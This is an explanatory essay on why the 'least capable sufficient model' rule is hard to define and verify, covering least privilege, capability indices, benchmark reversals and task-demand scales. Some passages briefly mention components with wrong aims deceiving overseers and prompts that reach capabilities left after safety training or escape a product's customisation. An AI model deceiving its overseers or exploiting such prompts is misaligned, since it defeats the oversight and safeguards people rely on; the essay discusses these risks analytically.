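# Why the "least capable sufficient model" is hard to define and verify for general-purpose AI

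## What does it mean to use the least capable model that suffices?

An organisation that uses AI can usually choose between several models. A firm that wants to sort its incoming mail, for example, can buy access to one of the strongest systems on the market, rent a far smaller one, or train a classifier that only sorts mail. One proposal for limiting the risks of AI is to use the least capable model that can do the job. The reasoning is that ability beyond what the task needs does not help with the task but can still cause harm, through a malicious user or the system's own mistakes.

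The rule comes from computer security, where engineers have tried for half a century to give each program only the access it needs. It is awkward to apply to AI because a modern model's skills, unlike access permissions, don't come as a list of items that someone can grant or withhold.

Anyone who says they used the least capable sufficient model is making two claims. The first is sufficiency, that the model does a stated task to a stated standard. The second is minimality, that every less capable model available falls short of that standard. If $P(m)$ is the performance of model $m$ on the task and $s$ is the standard, then sufficiency means $P(m) \ge s$, and minimality means $P(m') < s$ for every available model $m'$ that is less capable than $m$.

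Suppose the firm wants at least 98 of every 100 messages sorted into the right folder. It can run the model on a thousand old messages that its staff already sorted and count the correct results. If 985 are correct, the firm has decent evidence that the model is sufficient, as long as next year's mail resembles last year's. But the count is no evidence that the model is the least capable one that suffices. To show that, the firm would need to know how every weaker model performs, including models it has never tried and models that fail at first but would pass with better instructions. A single weaker model that passes would refute the claim, and a new release could do so even if the firm's own system hasn't changed. The phrase "less capable" also assumes that models can be ranked from weak to strong, which is a separate problem.

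### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of the security principle, which is that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. According to *Security Design Principles*, Saltzer had drawn up a first list of such principles a year earlier, based on his experience with Multics, an early multi-user computer system. The 1975 paper's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. For example, a payroll program needs to read staff records and write payslips, but it doesn't need to delete the records. The administrator therefore withholds permission to delete them, so that a bug or an intruder in the program cannot do so.

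The principle works because the operating system enforces the list, whatever the program does. This is a large advantage for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by using software tools). *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued, however well it reasons. The paper also explains that companies rarely reached the ideal with human staff because nobody could reset an employee's access for each new task, so they set it by job role. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can work out the permissions when the task is assigned.

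Even with least privilege, minimality has been harder to establish than sufficiency. *Minimal Oversight* (2026), which offers a formula for the right amount of delegated authority under some fairly strong assumptions, says least privilege "has remained a heuristic for fifty years". Administrators remove access that looks unnecessary, but they seldom prove that the remaining access is the minimum needed.

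### Permission and capability

A firm might run a mail assistant on a large language model, letting it read the inbox and draft replies but giving it no access to the payment system. This applies the principle of least privilege, and the assistant cannot send money. But other customers use the same model to write software and draft contracts, so the assistant has those skills too. Someone who gets it to follow their instructions could have it write malicious code or a convincing fraudulent letter. To limit capability as well as access, the firm would need a different model, or an altered one, that could not write the code.

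Neither limit can replace the other. A crude model with authority over payments can lose a great deal of money through a simple mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a narrow capability can have serious consequences when it operates through a powerful interface, and that several moderate abilities can add up to effective action inside a suitable workflow.

A system's capability is what it can do when well prompted and equipped, whether or not it normally does so. Its propensity is what it tends to do in use. For example, developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a model that declines to write a fraudulent letter 99 times in 100 has a low propensity to write one, but the one letter it does write shows that it has the capability. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) argue in *No More, No Less* that the underlying capability normally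 remains in a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) after safety training and output filters, and that some prompts can still reach it.

Elicitation means drawing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. Without it, a tester learns only what the model does when first asked. Poor elicitation can make a small model look insufficient when it would suffice, or make a large model look harmless when it is not.

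### General-purpose models

The mail assistant has so many unneeded skills because its model is general-purpose, meaning that it was trained on broad data and can competently do many distinct tasks. The EU AI Act, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how the provider places it on the market. Selling the model as a mail assistant therefore does not make it narrower.

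Wang and colleagues contrast general-purpose language models with task-specific models. The developer of a task-specific model starts with the task, collects inputs with known correct answers, and trains the model to reproduce those answers. Testing is then straightforward, because the developer can hold back some of the data and measure how often the model gets it right. The developer of a general-purpose language model instead trains it to predict missing words across enormous amounts of text. To do this well, the model forms an internal representation of language, which also works for tasks nobody trained it on. Further training on one task (fine-tuning) modifies this representation without replacing it, so Wang and colleagues still count a model as general-purpose after it has been fine-tuned for a single prediction task.

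A product built for one purpose can still run on a general-purpose model. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon customised GPT-3, a language model, for fantasy role-playing. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) describes how players found prompts that let them use the game for other purposes and gave them access to all of GPT-3's capabilities.

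Their paper also identifies a problem with the word "task". Several definitions then proposed for the Act relied on counting distinct tasks, but there was no agreed way to count them. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists some 19,500 task statements and, more coarsely, about 300 work activities. The longer list treats recommending economic policies and advising on economic policies as two tasks. The rule about least capable models has the same problem. A very small model may suffice if the firm describes its task as sorting mail, but if it describes the same project as handling customer correspondence, the small model fails and the least capable model that suffices is a much stronger one.

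### Who has proposed such rules, and what they would limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend), proposed an early version of this idea for the builders of the first artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Minimality principle*, a wiki page last edited in 2017, he argues that in their position "building a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous", so they should have the AGI carry out the least dangerous plan that keeps later AGIs from destroying the world. He measures a plan's danger by the thinking it requires of the AGI, so a plan with few risky-looking physical actions may still be very dangerous. He applies the same principle to the system's inner workings. If searching for strategies across every possible domain is dangerous but sometimes necessary, most operations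 should search within one domain, and the wider searches should be rare and visible to the programmers. The principle limits how a system uses its capability. It concerns the design of one system, so it offers little help to a firm comparing products.

*The Family of “Least X” Principles*, an online design guide for systems made of several AI components, contains the version closest to the rule. Its "principle of least intelligence" is to give each component "the minimum cognitive capability needed for its task". A component that checks database queries for one known kind of attack needs less general intelligence than one that designs the security of the whole database. The guide treats least privilege, least autonomy and least scope as separate principles, each with its own limit. In its examples, a component that writes code has high intelligence and low privilege, while one that verifies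 security has medium intelligence and high privilege because it must read the live configuration.

The guide also proposes an "intelligence budget", by analogy with the memory budgets that programmers use. Memory is measured in bytes, but the guide gives no unit for what this budget would cover, such as problem-solving depth and creative reasoning. Its companion principle of least generality is easier to apply. A developer first considers whether fixed rules would do the job, then an ordinary algorithm, then a narrow model, and turns to a general-purpose model only when those fail. Developers who follow this procedure honestly will sometimes find that they don't need an AI model.

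Rauba and colleagues want to limit capability inside a single model, request by request. They add a dial to the model. At lower settings it has fewer internal computations available, and everything it can compute at a low setting it can also compute at a higher one. Their objective contains both halves of the rule in one line:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_x[g(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_x[r] \ge u_0$$

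Here $x$ is a request, $g(x)$ is the dial setting that the control policy $\phi$ picks for it, $r$ is the answer's score between 0 and 1, and $u_0$ is the target. The constraint on the right is sufficiency, and the minimisation on the left is minimality. Sufficiency holds on average, so individual requests may still fail. "Least" means the lowest setting of this one model's dial, so the comparison excludes any different, smaller model that would also meet the target.

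A proposal with similar wording has quite another purpose. Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, argue that developers should aim for "task-relevant sufficiency" instead of maximal generality, with a coordinating program that sends each sub-task to the "least capable model" able to handle it. Their concern is energy and money. They would choose the model that maximises

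$$\frac{P(M)}{E(M) + \lambda C(M)}$$

where $P$ is performance in the domain, $E$ is energy use over the model's lifetime, $C$ is economic cost, and $\lambda$ stands for the constraints of the deployment. Capability does not appear in the denominator. Nor does the formula contain a standard that the model must meet, although the accompanying text asks for expert-level performance. Suppose a job needs 90% accuracy, and the choice is between a model that scores 60% at a combined cost of 1 and a model that scores 95% at a cost of 2. The ratios are 0.60 and 0.475, and the formula selects the model that cannot do the job. It needs a floor on $P$ before it expresses sufficiency. The models that Belova and colleagues have in mind are also far from weak: they hope for specialists that surpass human experts within one field. That is a limit on breadth.

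Other recent proposals use the language of minimal capability but limit an agent's access rather than its skill. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the principle of least privilege requires that an agent's "capabilities" stay at the minimum for its current task, but the practical guidance concerns permissions, tool access and the isolation of running programs. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) limits which tools an agent sees and leaves the underlying model as skilled as before. Security engineers have long used "capability" for a token that grants access, so the usage is natural, but a reader who goes only by the titles will overestimate how many people have worked on the problem of excess skill.

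*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) starts from a gap in least privilege. Suppose the mail assistant, which has no permission to make payments, saves summaries to a shared folder. If a second agent that can make payments reads the folder and acts on what it finds, the assistant may still cause a payment. To account for this, Parisel draws a graph of the organisation's agents. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Their actions must also span enough of the organisation, with extra weight for sensitive areas, to reach a threshold set by the owner of the security policy. An agent's effective autonomy includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. The calculation uses permissions, communication links and the layout of the organisation, but not the model's capability, so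 replacing the assistant's model with one ten times as capable would not change the graph.

### The reasons for the rule

Rauba and colleagues argue mainly from the risk of misuse. They cite a figure of over a billion people using language models every day, so even a small risk per conversation adds up. Acquiring dangerous biological knowledge once required years of training. A model that explains it step by step removes that barrier, which it can only do if it has the knowledge.

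*The Family of “Least X” Principles* argues for limiting components' abilities in case the system itself goes wrong. It says that a component with limited abilities can do only limited damage, even if it turns out to have the wrong aims. The guide adds that a component that can only summarise biology papers could not deceive its overseers, because deception requires reasoning about them and keeping a story consistent. It also argues that narrow components are easier to test because a tester can cover the situations they will meet.

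Energy use is another consideration. Belova and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters, running on a laptop, can answer a short prompt using about 3 joules. They concede that people may send many more prompts if each uses so little energy, in which case total energy use might not fall.

These arguments do not settle whether weaker models are safer, which is an empirical question. They also favour different models. A firm worried about electricity costs would accept a small model that specialises in organic chemistry. A firm worried about misuse might prefer a larger, more expensive model that knows no chemistry, and a firm worried about deception would care more about how well the model plans than about what it knows. The three firms would agree on which model is "the least capable" only if they ranked the models the same way.

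## Can AI models be ranked from less to more capable?

The word "least" is meaningful only if the models can be ordered by capability. Let $M$ be the set of systems a firm could use, and write $m \preceq m'$ when $m$ is no more capable than $m'$. Let $S$ be the set of systems in $M$ that meet the standard for a given task. A system in $S$ is *least* if it is no more capable than every other system in $S$. It is *minimal* if no system in $S$ is strictly less capable than it. The two definitions describe the same system if all the candidates can be ranked from weakest to strongest, but when some pairs can't be ranked, a system can be minimal without being least.

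Suppose we measure capability by scores in coding and medicine, and count one model as no more capable than another only if it scores no higher in either. Model A scores 4 in coding and 2 in medicine, B scores 2 and 4, and C scores 5 and 5. The task needs at least 2 in each, so all three suffice. A and B are both less capable than C, so a firm that used C would have broken the rule. But A and B can't be ranked against each other, so the task has no single "least capable sufficient model". A firm using A and a firm using B could each truthfully say that no less capable model would suffice.

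The least capable sufficient model also depends on the task and on which models are available. If the task required a coding score of 3, B would no longer be sufficient, and A would be the least capable model that is. If someone released a model D that scored 2 in both skills, it would rank below all the others and be the least capable sufficient model for the original task.

Adding up the scores ranks the two models, but the order depends on how each skill is weighted. If coding has weight $w$ and medicine $1-w$, A totals $2+2w$ and B totals $4-2w$. A therefore counts as less capable when $w$ is below one half, and B when it is above. A firm that mainly fears malicious code would set $w$ high and choose B, the weaker coder, as the less capable model. That seems like the right choice for that firm, but it depends on the firm's judgement about which excess ability is worse, which no test of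 the models could supply.

### The case for a single ranking

Real models may not look much like A and B. A model that does well on one benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) usually does well on others. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both put the models in exactly the same order. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories, such as maths and coding. This agreement is strong, but if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 still means that nearly one pair of models in four swaps places between the two tests.

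Epoch condenses this kind of data into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model $m$ gets one capability number $C_m$. Each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and the expected score is

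$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on the benchmark with the shallower slope and from 25% to 72% on the one with the steeper slope.

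A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. No model needs a score on every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used only 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. If one model has scores on both an easy test and a hard one, those scores link the difficulties of the two tests, so a model with a score on only the hard test can be placed on the same scale.

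Epoch's index has no natural unit, because its predictions stay the same if every gap between models is stretched and every slope is flattened to match. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. This hardly matters for the rule, since identifying the "least" capable model requires only an order.

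The single number predicts quite a lot. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report that predicted and actual results match with an average $R^2$ of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit). They also compared the index with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The index had an $R^2$ of 0.85 with time horizons, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks that had enough data to test.

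Other researchers have measured how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90% across 19 models and 5 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, using a larger and more varied set of benchmarks.

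Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. A sample that runs from GPT-2 to the latest releases will show one dominant factor almost automatically, because the newer models are better at almost everything. Epoch gives this warning about its own correlations. When Krakauer split his models by period, one factor explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. The later group has only four models, so this is weak evidence at most. Still, a firm choosing a model compares products on sale at the same time, and the high percentages probably overstate how much of the difference between those products one factor explains.

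The single ranking is also partly an assumption. In the formula above, every benchmark's expected score rises with $C_m$, so the index predicts that every benchmark will rank the models in the same order. Real reversals show up only as errors in the fit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capabilities plainly don't reduce to one number, and say they chose one for simplicity.

### What an index leaves out

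The ECI is weakest for small and specialised models, which matter most to the rule. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score while being very capable in its field. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it adds that its coverage of smaller models is "spottier" because it prioritises frontier models. A model also needs at least four benchmark scores between 0.1 and 0.9 to enter the index. A classifier that only sorts mail has none, so it is not ranked, even though it may well be the model the firm should use.

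A model's position on an index is also relative. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, points out that the ECI shows how models compare but not what any model can do in absolute terms. So a firm can't tell from the index whether a model is good enough for its task. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) object that a reference point made of other models is volatile when models change so fast. They prefer fixed scales of task demand.

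The weighting problem from the A and B example also arises when choosing benchmarks. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) added several copies of some benchmarks to a collection covering 354 model configurations. In an index with equal weights, this moved the models by 1.95 places on average, although the models had not changed. The paper's own index, which gives less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, reduced the average shift to 0.63 places. Both shifts are small relative to 354 places. The method controls how much a duplicate counts, but it doesn't determine how much weight a firm should give coding relative to medicine.

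### Models that change places

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 are a real example of A and B. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, reproduces their scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently. Opus 5 scores 63.1 on the general Intelligence Index and 61.2 on the Coding Agent Index, while Fable 5 scores 62.1 and 68.1. If both models suffice for a task, a firm that goes by the general index will choose Fable 5 as the less capable model, even though it is clearly the better coding agent and could therefore pose a greater risk of producing malicious code.

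The order of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also depends on the benchmark. According to OpenAI's launch table, as relayed by the software vendor Vellum, Astra leads by 97.6% to 87.8% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, Fable 5.1 leads by 65.0% to 57.2% when the models can use tools.

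Even a model and its direct successor may be impossible to rank. In its own tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored 19 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Terminal-Bench v4.0, which tests command-line work. But Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower on GDPval-AA v2, a set of economically valuable tasks. That gap is modest, since under the usual Elo formula the older model would win about 56% of direct comparisons.

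Some of these reversals follow a pattern. After removing the general factor, Epoch found a smaller, only borderline significant factor that reflects relative strength at agentic tasks and weakness at vision and maths. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the same pattern in later data. In maths, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index, so that gap may be closing.

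How often models change places in a ranking depends on the kind of test. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual models, the identity of the model accounted for 66.7% of the variation in scores on language-understanding tests, which is consistent with a single ranking. On reasoning tests, the largest share of the variation (46.3%) came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. This effect was typically about 12 percentage points, twice the typical difference between a model's overall level and the average, so a ranking from one reasoning test is a poor guide to the ranking on another.

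The obvious fix is to score each model on more than one ability. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, tested 65 models on 109,564 questions and tried to predict their results on 112 tasks held back from the analysis. A method that scored models on several abilities predicted better than one that used a single ability. Using a model's answers to just 16 questions, its predictions were off by less than 7 percentage points on average. The method still included a general ability that applied to every question, so the finding supports adding other abilities to the general one rather than replacing it.

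*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, distinguished four skills by including people as well as AI models among the test-takers. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models do the reverse, so giving each test-taker a single score can't reproduce both rankings. The four-skill version predicted held-out scores far better than a single scale. But only 6% of the table of test results was filled in, and the analysis didn't produce a single set of skills until the researchers added assumptions about which test-takers should improve on which others. Even then, four in ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently from the rest.

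Those assumptions included an ordering like the one in the A and B example. One group of people ranked above another only if it was at least as good on every skill. The researchers left pairs with no obvious order unranked, such as a top performer and a committee of experts. A regulator could order AI models the same way, but a finer list of skills would leave fewer pairs with an order. If the skills were unrelated, the chance that one of two models would be at least as good as the other on all $k$ of them would be $2^{1-k}$, which is a half for two skills and an eighth for four. Real skills rise together, so the true chance is higher, but it also falls as skills are added.

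Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* offers a compromise by giving each field, such as software engineering or maths, its own complete ranking of models. It keeps the estimated difficulty and slope of each benchmark and recalculates the models' capabilities using only that field's benchmarks. A firm worried about one specific ability can use the ranking for that field to look for the lowest-ranked model that suffices. If the firm is worried about abilities in several fields, a model that ranks below another in one field may rank above it in a different one.

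### The same weights at different settings

In practice, a test score belongs to a system, which includes the model's weights, its tools, its effort setting (how much it reasons before answering), and its scaffold (the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts). The same model can therefore have several scores on one test, although the discussion so far has assumed only one.

Differences in scaffold, the software around a model, can make two scores hard to compare. OpenAI's launch table, as Vellum relays it, gives Astra 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. MindStudio, another vendor, objects in its post *GPT-6 Astra benchmarks analysis* that Astra was tested with a special adapter, while the older models in the chart were tested under less favourable conditions. Readers therefore can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes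 from the model and how much from the scaffold. MindStudio also concedes that the adapter may be closer to how people use the product.

A model's score also depends on its effort setting. On Artificial Analysis' *Engineering Index*, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 73 at maximum effort and 70 at each of the next two settings. Opus 5 and Fable 5 are only one point apart on the firm's general index, so a change of setting could plausibly reverse their order.

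A small model can also outscore a large one by using more computation when it answers. Ho and colleagues' estimates use a scale on which the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 at high effort scores 2.65. The small reasoning model o1-mini scores 2.16 at high effort, while GPT-4.5, a much larger OpenAI model that answers without long reasoning, scores 2.09. The gap is narrow, and the two models were also trained differently, so the extra computation explains only part of it.

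Researchers handle these variants differently. Epoch publishes one index value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test results, likewise keeps only the most successful scaffold for each model and benchmark. Its ranking of 74 models correlates at 0.84 with Epoch's. The four-skill analysis treats each effort setting as a separate test-taker and does not rank the settings of one model, on the grounds that a model can overthink.

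The rule seems to need both conventions, because sufficiency depends on the system as the firm will run it, with its actual tools and effort setting, while excess capability depends on the most that anyone who gets hold of the model could make it do. A firm that runs a very strong model at low effort may get mediocre performance and still be exposed to everything the model can do at high effort, if a user or an intruder can change the setting. The candidates in $M$ should therefore be whole systems, and the same weights may appear in $M$ many times.

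A low score may not reflect low capability. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) pushed models towards or away from traits such as risk aversion. They found predictable differences in task performance between systems with similar capabilities. In their account, more capability always helps, but a trait helps only within a certain range. A model that is too cautious to answer can therefore rank below a less capable one that guesses.

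### Training compute, size and price

Testing is laborious, so it would be convenient to rank models by a number anyone can look up, most naturally parameter count. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and linked about 40% of the variation in scores to size. They also estimated how reliable the effect of size is across benchmarks, architectures and contributors, on a scale from 0 to 1. For raw scores the reliability was 0.53, meaning that the effect's variation between contexts was almost as large as its average strength. For the general factor behind the scores it was 0.97. Size is therefore a good guide to general ability on average, but it predicts performance on a given test poorly. In some cases, gains from scale on one benchmark accompanied losses on another.

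Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is also an imperfect measure of capability because developers improve their methods and get more from the same amount each year. Ho and colleagues use their index to estimate how fast this happens. An older model may have used more compute than a newer one and still be worse. Training compute also excludes the calculation a model does when it answers, and that calculation is how o1-mini overtook GPT-4.5.

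Price is an even worse measure of capability because it includes the seller's margin and depends on what competitors charge. Providers usually charge by the token (a word or fragment of a word), and the number of tokens varies widely between tasks. Krumdick and colleagues found that, for one model, an average question about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run as a question about world religions. A model that is cheap per token but reasons at length can therefore cost more per task than an expensive one that answers in a line. GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI sold as its small, cheap model, has an estimated capability of 1.66 on the scale above, slightly higher than the original GPT-4's.

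Size is most useful for ranking models within one family. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats the Qwen3 series, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, as a fixed order from weak to strong, but works out a new order for each benchmark when it mixes Qwen models with Llama, GLM and DeepSeek. A firm that tested every Qwen3 model on its task could reasonably claim to have used the smallest one that passed, but the claim would not cover models outside the series.

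## How much capability does a task need?

Even with an agreed ranking of models, a firm would have to work out how far down the ranking it could go. For mail sorting, it can simply try a few models. To choose without trying every candidate, it would need to measure what the task requires in units that also apply to models, and there is no accepted way to do this. The most developed attempts either rate the abilities a task requires or record how long a skilled person takes to do it. With either approach, the firm must still decide how often the model has to succeed.

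### Rating tasks on fixed scales

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, put tasks and models on the same scales. Their ADeLe collection holds 16,108 test items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Each item has a demand profile, made up of ratings from 0 to 5 (5 means "5 or more") on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are general abilities, such as logical reasoning and attention, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the item is and how long it takes.

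For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 run roughly from primary school to graduate study. On every scale, the researchers aimed for each level to be answerable by a tenth as many people as the level below. That was only a rule of thumb, and Romero and colleagues have since tried to replace it with data. They took published human results from tests such as PISA, the international school survey, and had a language model estimate how the world's population would do on the same questions. A firm doesn't need the human figures as long as its task and the models are measured on the same scales.

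GPT-4o rated the items using written descriptions of each level. Five of the researchers also rated samples of 50 items per scale. After they settled their disagreements, their ratings matched GPT-4o's well, averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. A firm could use a language model to rate a few hundred of the firm's messages in the same way.

To measure a model, Zhou and colleagues run it on the items and plot its success rate against the demand level, one scale at a time. They fit the same S-shaped (logistic) curve that Epoch uses for its index, with the demand level in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The curve has a steepness $a$, and the model's ability $\theta$ is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It got 62% of the items used for that estimate right. Adding hundreds of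 copies of the hardest items would have lowered its score to below 40% but left its ability at 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not have changed. A model's ability also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested, so it avoids one of the main problems with capability indices.

A model with an ability of 4.3 fails about half of the items at that level, so the number needs converting before a firm can use it. The highest demand level at which the model meets a standard $s$ is

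$$d_s = \theta - \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For a standard of 98%, the logarithm is about 3.9. If the steepness $a$ were 2 (an invented value), the model would meet the standard up to level 2.4, but if it were 1, only up to level 0.4. Two models with the same ability can therefore differ greatly in which tasks they can do reliably. Real curves also vary in steepness, and Zhou and colleagues found that they were flattest for knowledge of the social sciences. Some weak models fall well short of 100% even at level 0, so they would not meet a strict standard on any task.

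### How well the profiles predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an item's ratings predict which models will get it right. For each of 15 language models, they trained a small statistical predictor on the model's past results. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to an item the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on whole new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, which needs far more computation, scored 0.84, 0.79 and 0.69. The ratings-based predictors therefore did better mainly on unfamiliar tasks.

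Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives the result as about 88% accuracy for models like GPT-4o. This figure seems to be the AUROC for GPT-4o, which was 0.88 in the 2025 paper. An AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions were right.

A firm choosing a model cares more about how many messages will go wrong than about which ones, so the useful figure is the typical gap between the predicted and actual success rates. It was about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. These are good results, but a firm that needs to know whether a model gets 98% or 99.5% of its mail right has to detect a difference of 1.5 points, which is smaller than the typical gap on new tasks. On an unfamiliar task, the profiles could help the firm draw up a shortlist, but it would still have to test the shortlisted models.

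The collection is also a poor match for the tasks where the rule about least capable models would help most. Zhou and colleagues chose only benchmarks on which models at about GPT-4's level scored below 75%, and they say the collection has few items easy enough for the weakest models. The AUROC on familiar tasks was only about 0.78 for models with one to two billion parameters. A firm can't discard its customers' unclear messages, but Zhou and colleagues removed more than a quarter of their original 21,996 items, mostly because the question was unclear, the official answer looked doubtful or two automatic graders disagreed.

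### When a task makes several demands at once

Answering a complaint about a faulty heart monitor may require medical knowledge, some arithmetic and tact. Each of Zhou and colleagues' curves covers one scale, so it uses only items that are not rated higher on any other scale. For example, an item rated 2 for picking out relevant information counts towards that curve only if all its other ratings are 2 or less. This stops a gap in medical knowledge from being mistaken for a failure to pick out relevant information. But the curve treats an item with one demand at level 4 the same as an item with ten demands at that level, though the second is probably harder.

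Testing every combination of levels would take $6^{19}$ items, or about 600 trillion. The statistical predictors avoid this by learning from past results which combinations cause failures, but they can only learn from combinations like those in the collection. Anyone who compares a model's profile directly with a task's must assume how abilities combine. In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, a model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict failure because the model's second ability is 2 and the task needs 4. This assumes that the model's third ability, three levels higher than the task needs, can't make up for the shortfall.

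Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, turn this assumption into a number that a researcher can adjust. Let $m_k$ be the margin by which a model's ability $k$ exceeds what the task demands, which is negative if the ability falls short. For a task that draws on $K$ abilities, they calculate

$$z = \alpha - \frac{1}{\tau}\ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{-\tau m_k}\right), \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

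where $P$ is the chance of success and $\alpha$ is a constant. When $\tau$ is close to zero, $z$ depends on the average margin, so strengths offset weaknesses. When $\tau$ is very large, it depends on the smallest margin, so the weakest ability decides the result. Suppose $\alpha$ is zero, and a model exceeds the demand by 2 on one ability and falls short by 2 on another. Its chance of success is 50% if strengths fully offset weaknesses and 12% if the weakest ability decides. At $\tau = 1$, the value Prunty and colleagues settled on, it is 21%.

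They chose that value by simulating 20 agents with known abilities, generating test results for them, and looking for the value of $\tau$ that best recovered the abilities from the results. They generated and analysed the results with the same formula, so the exercise shows only that the method is consistent with itself. Prunty and colleagues leave open whether real tasks behave this way. Until someone finds out, two careful analysts could use the same profiles and disagree about whether a model is sufficient.

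### Matching AI systems to workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which work to give to AI, so they measured AI systems and jobs separately and then compared them. They ran six systems from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 test items, each rated for how much it demanded of different abilities. They began with 18 cognitive abilities, such as planning and several kinds of memory. They dropped two because the ratings from two language models did not match, and merged the other 16 into eight because items that demanded one ability tended to demand certain others.

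The data on jobs came from questionnaires completed by 410 employees in six fields, ranging from warehouse work to programming. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, then designed an imaginary "robot helper" for each activity by choosing the five abilities it would need most and dividing 100 points among them. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its abilities, weighted by these points.

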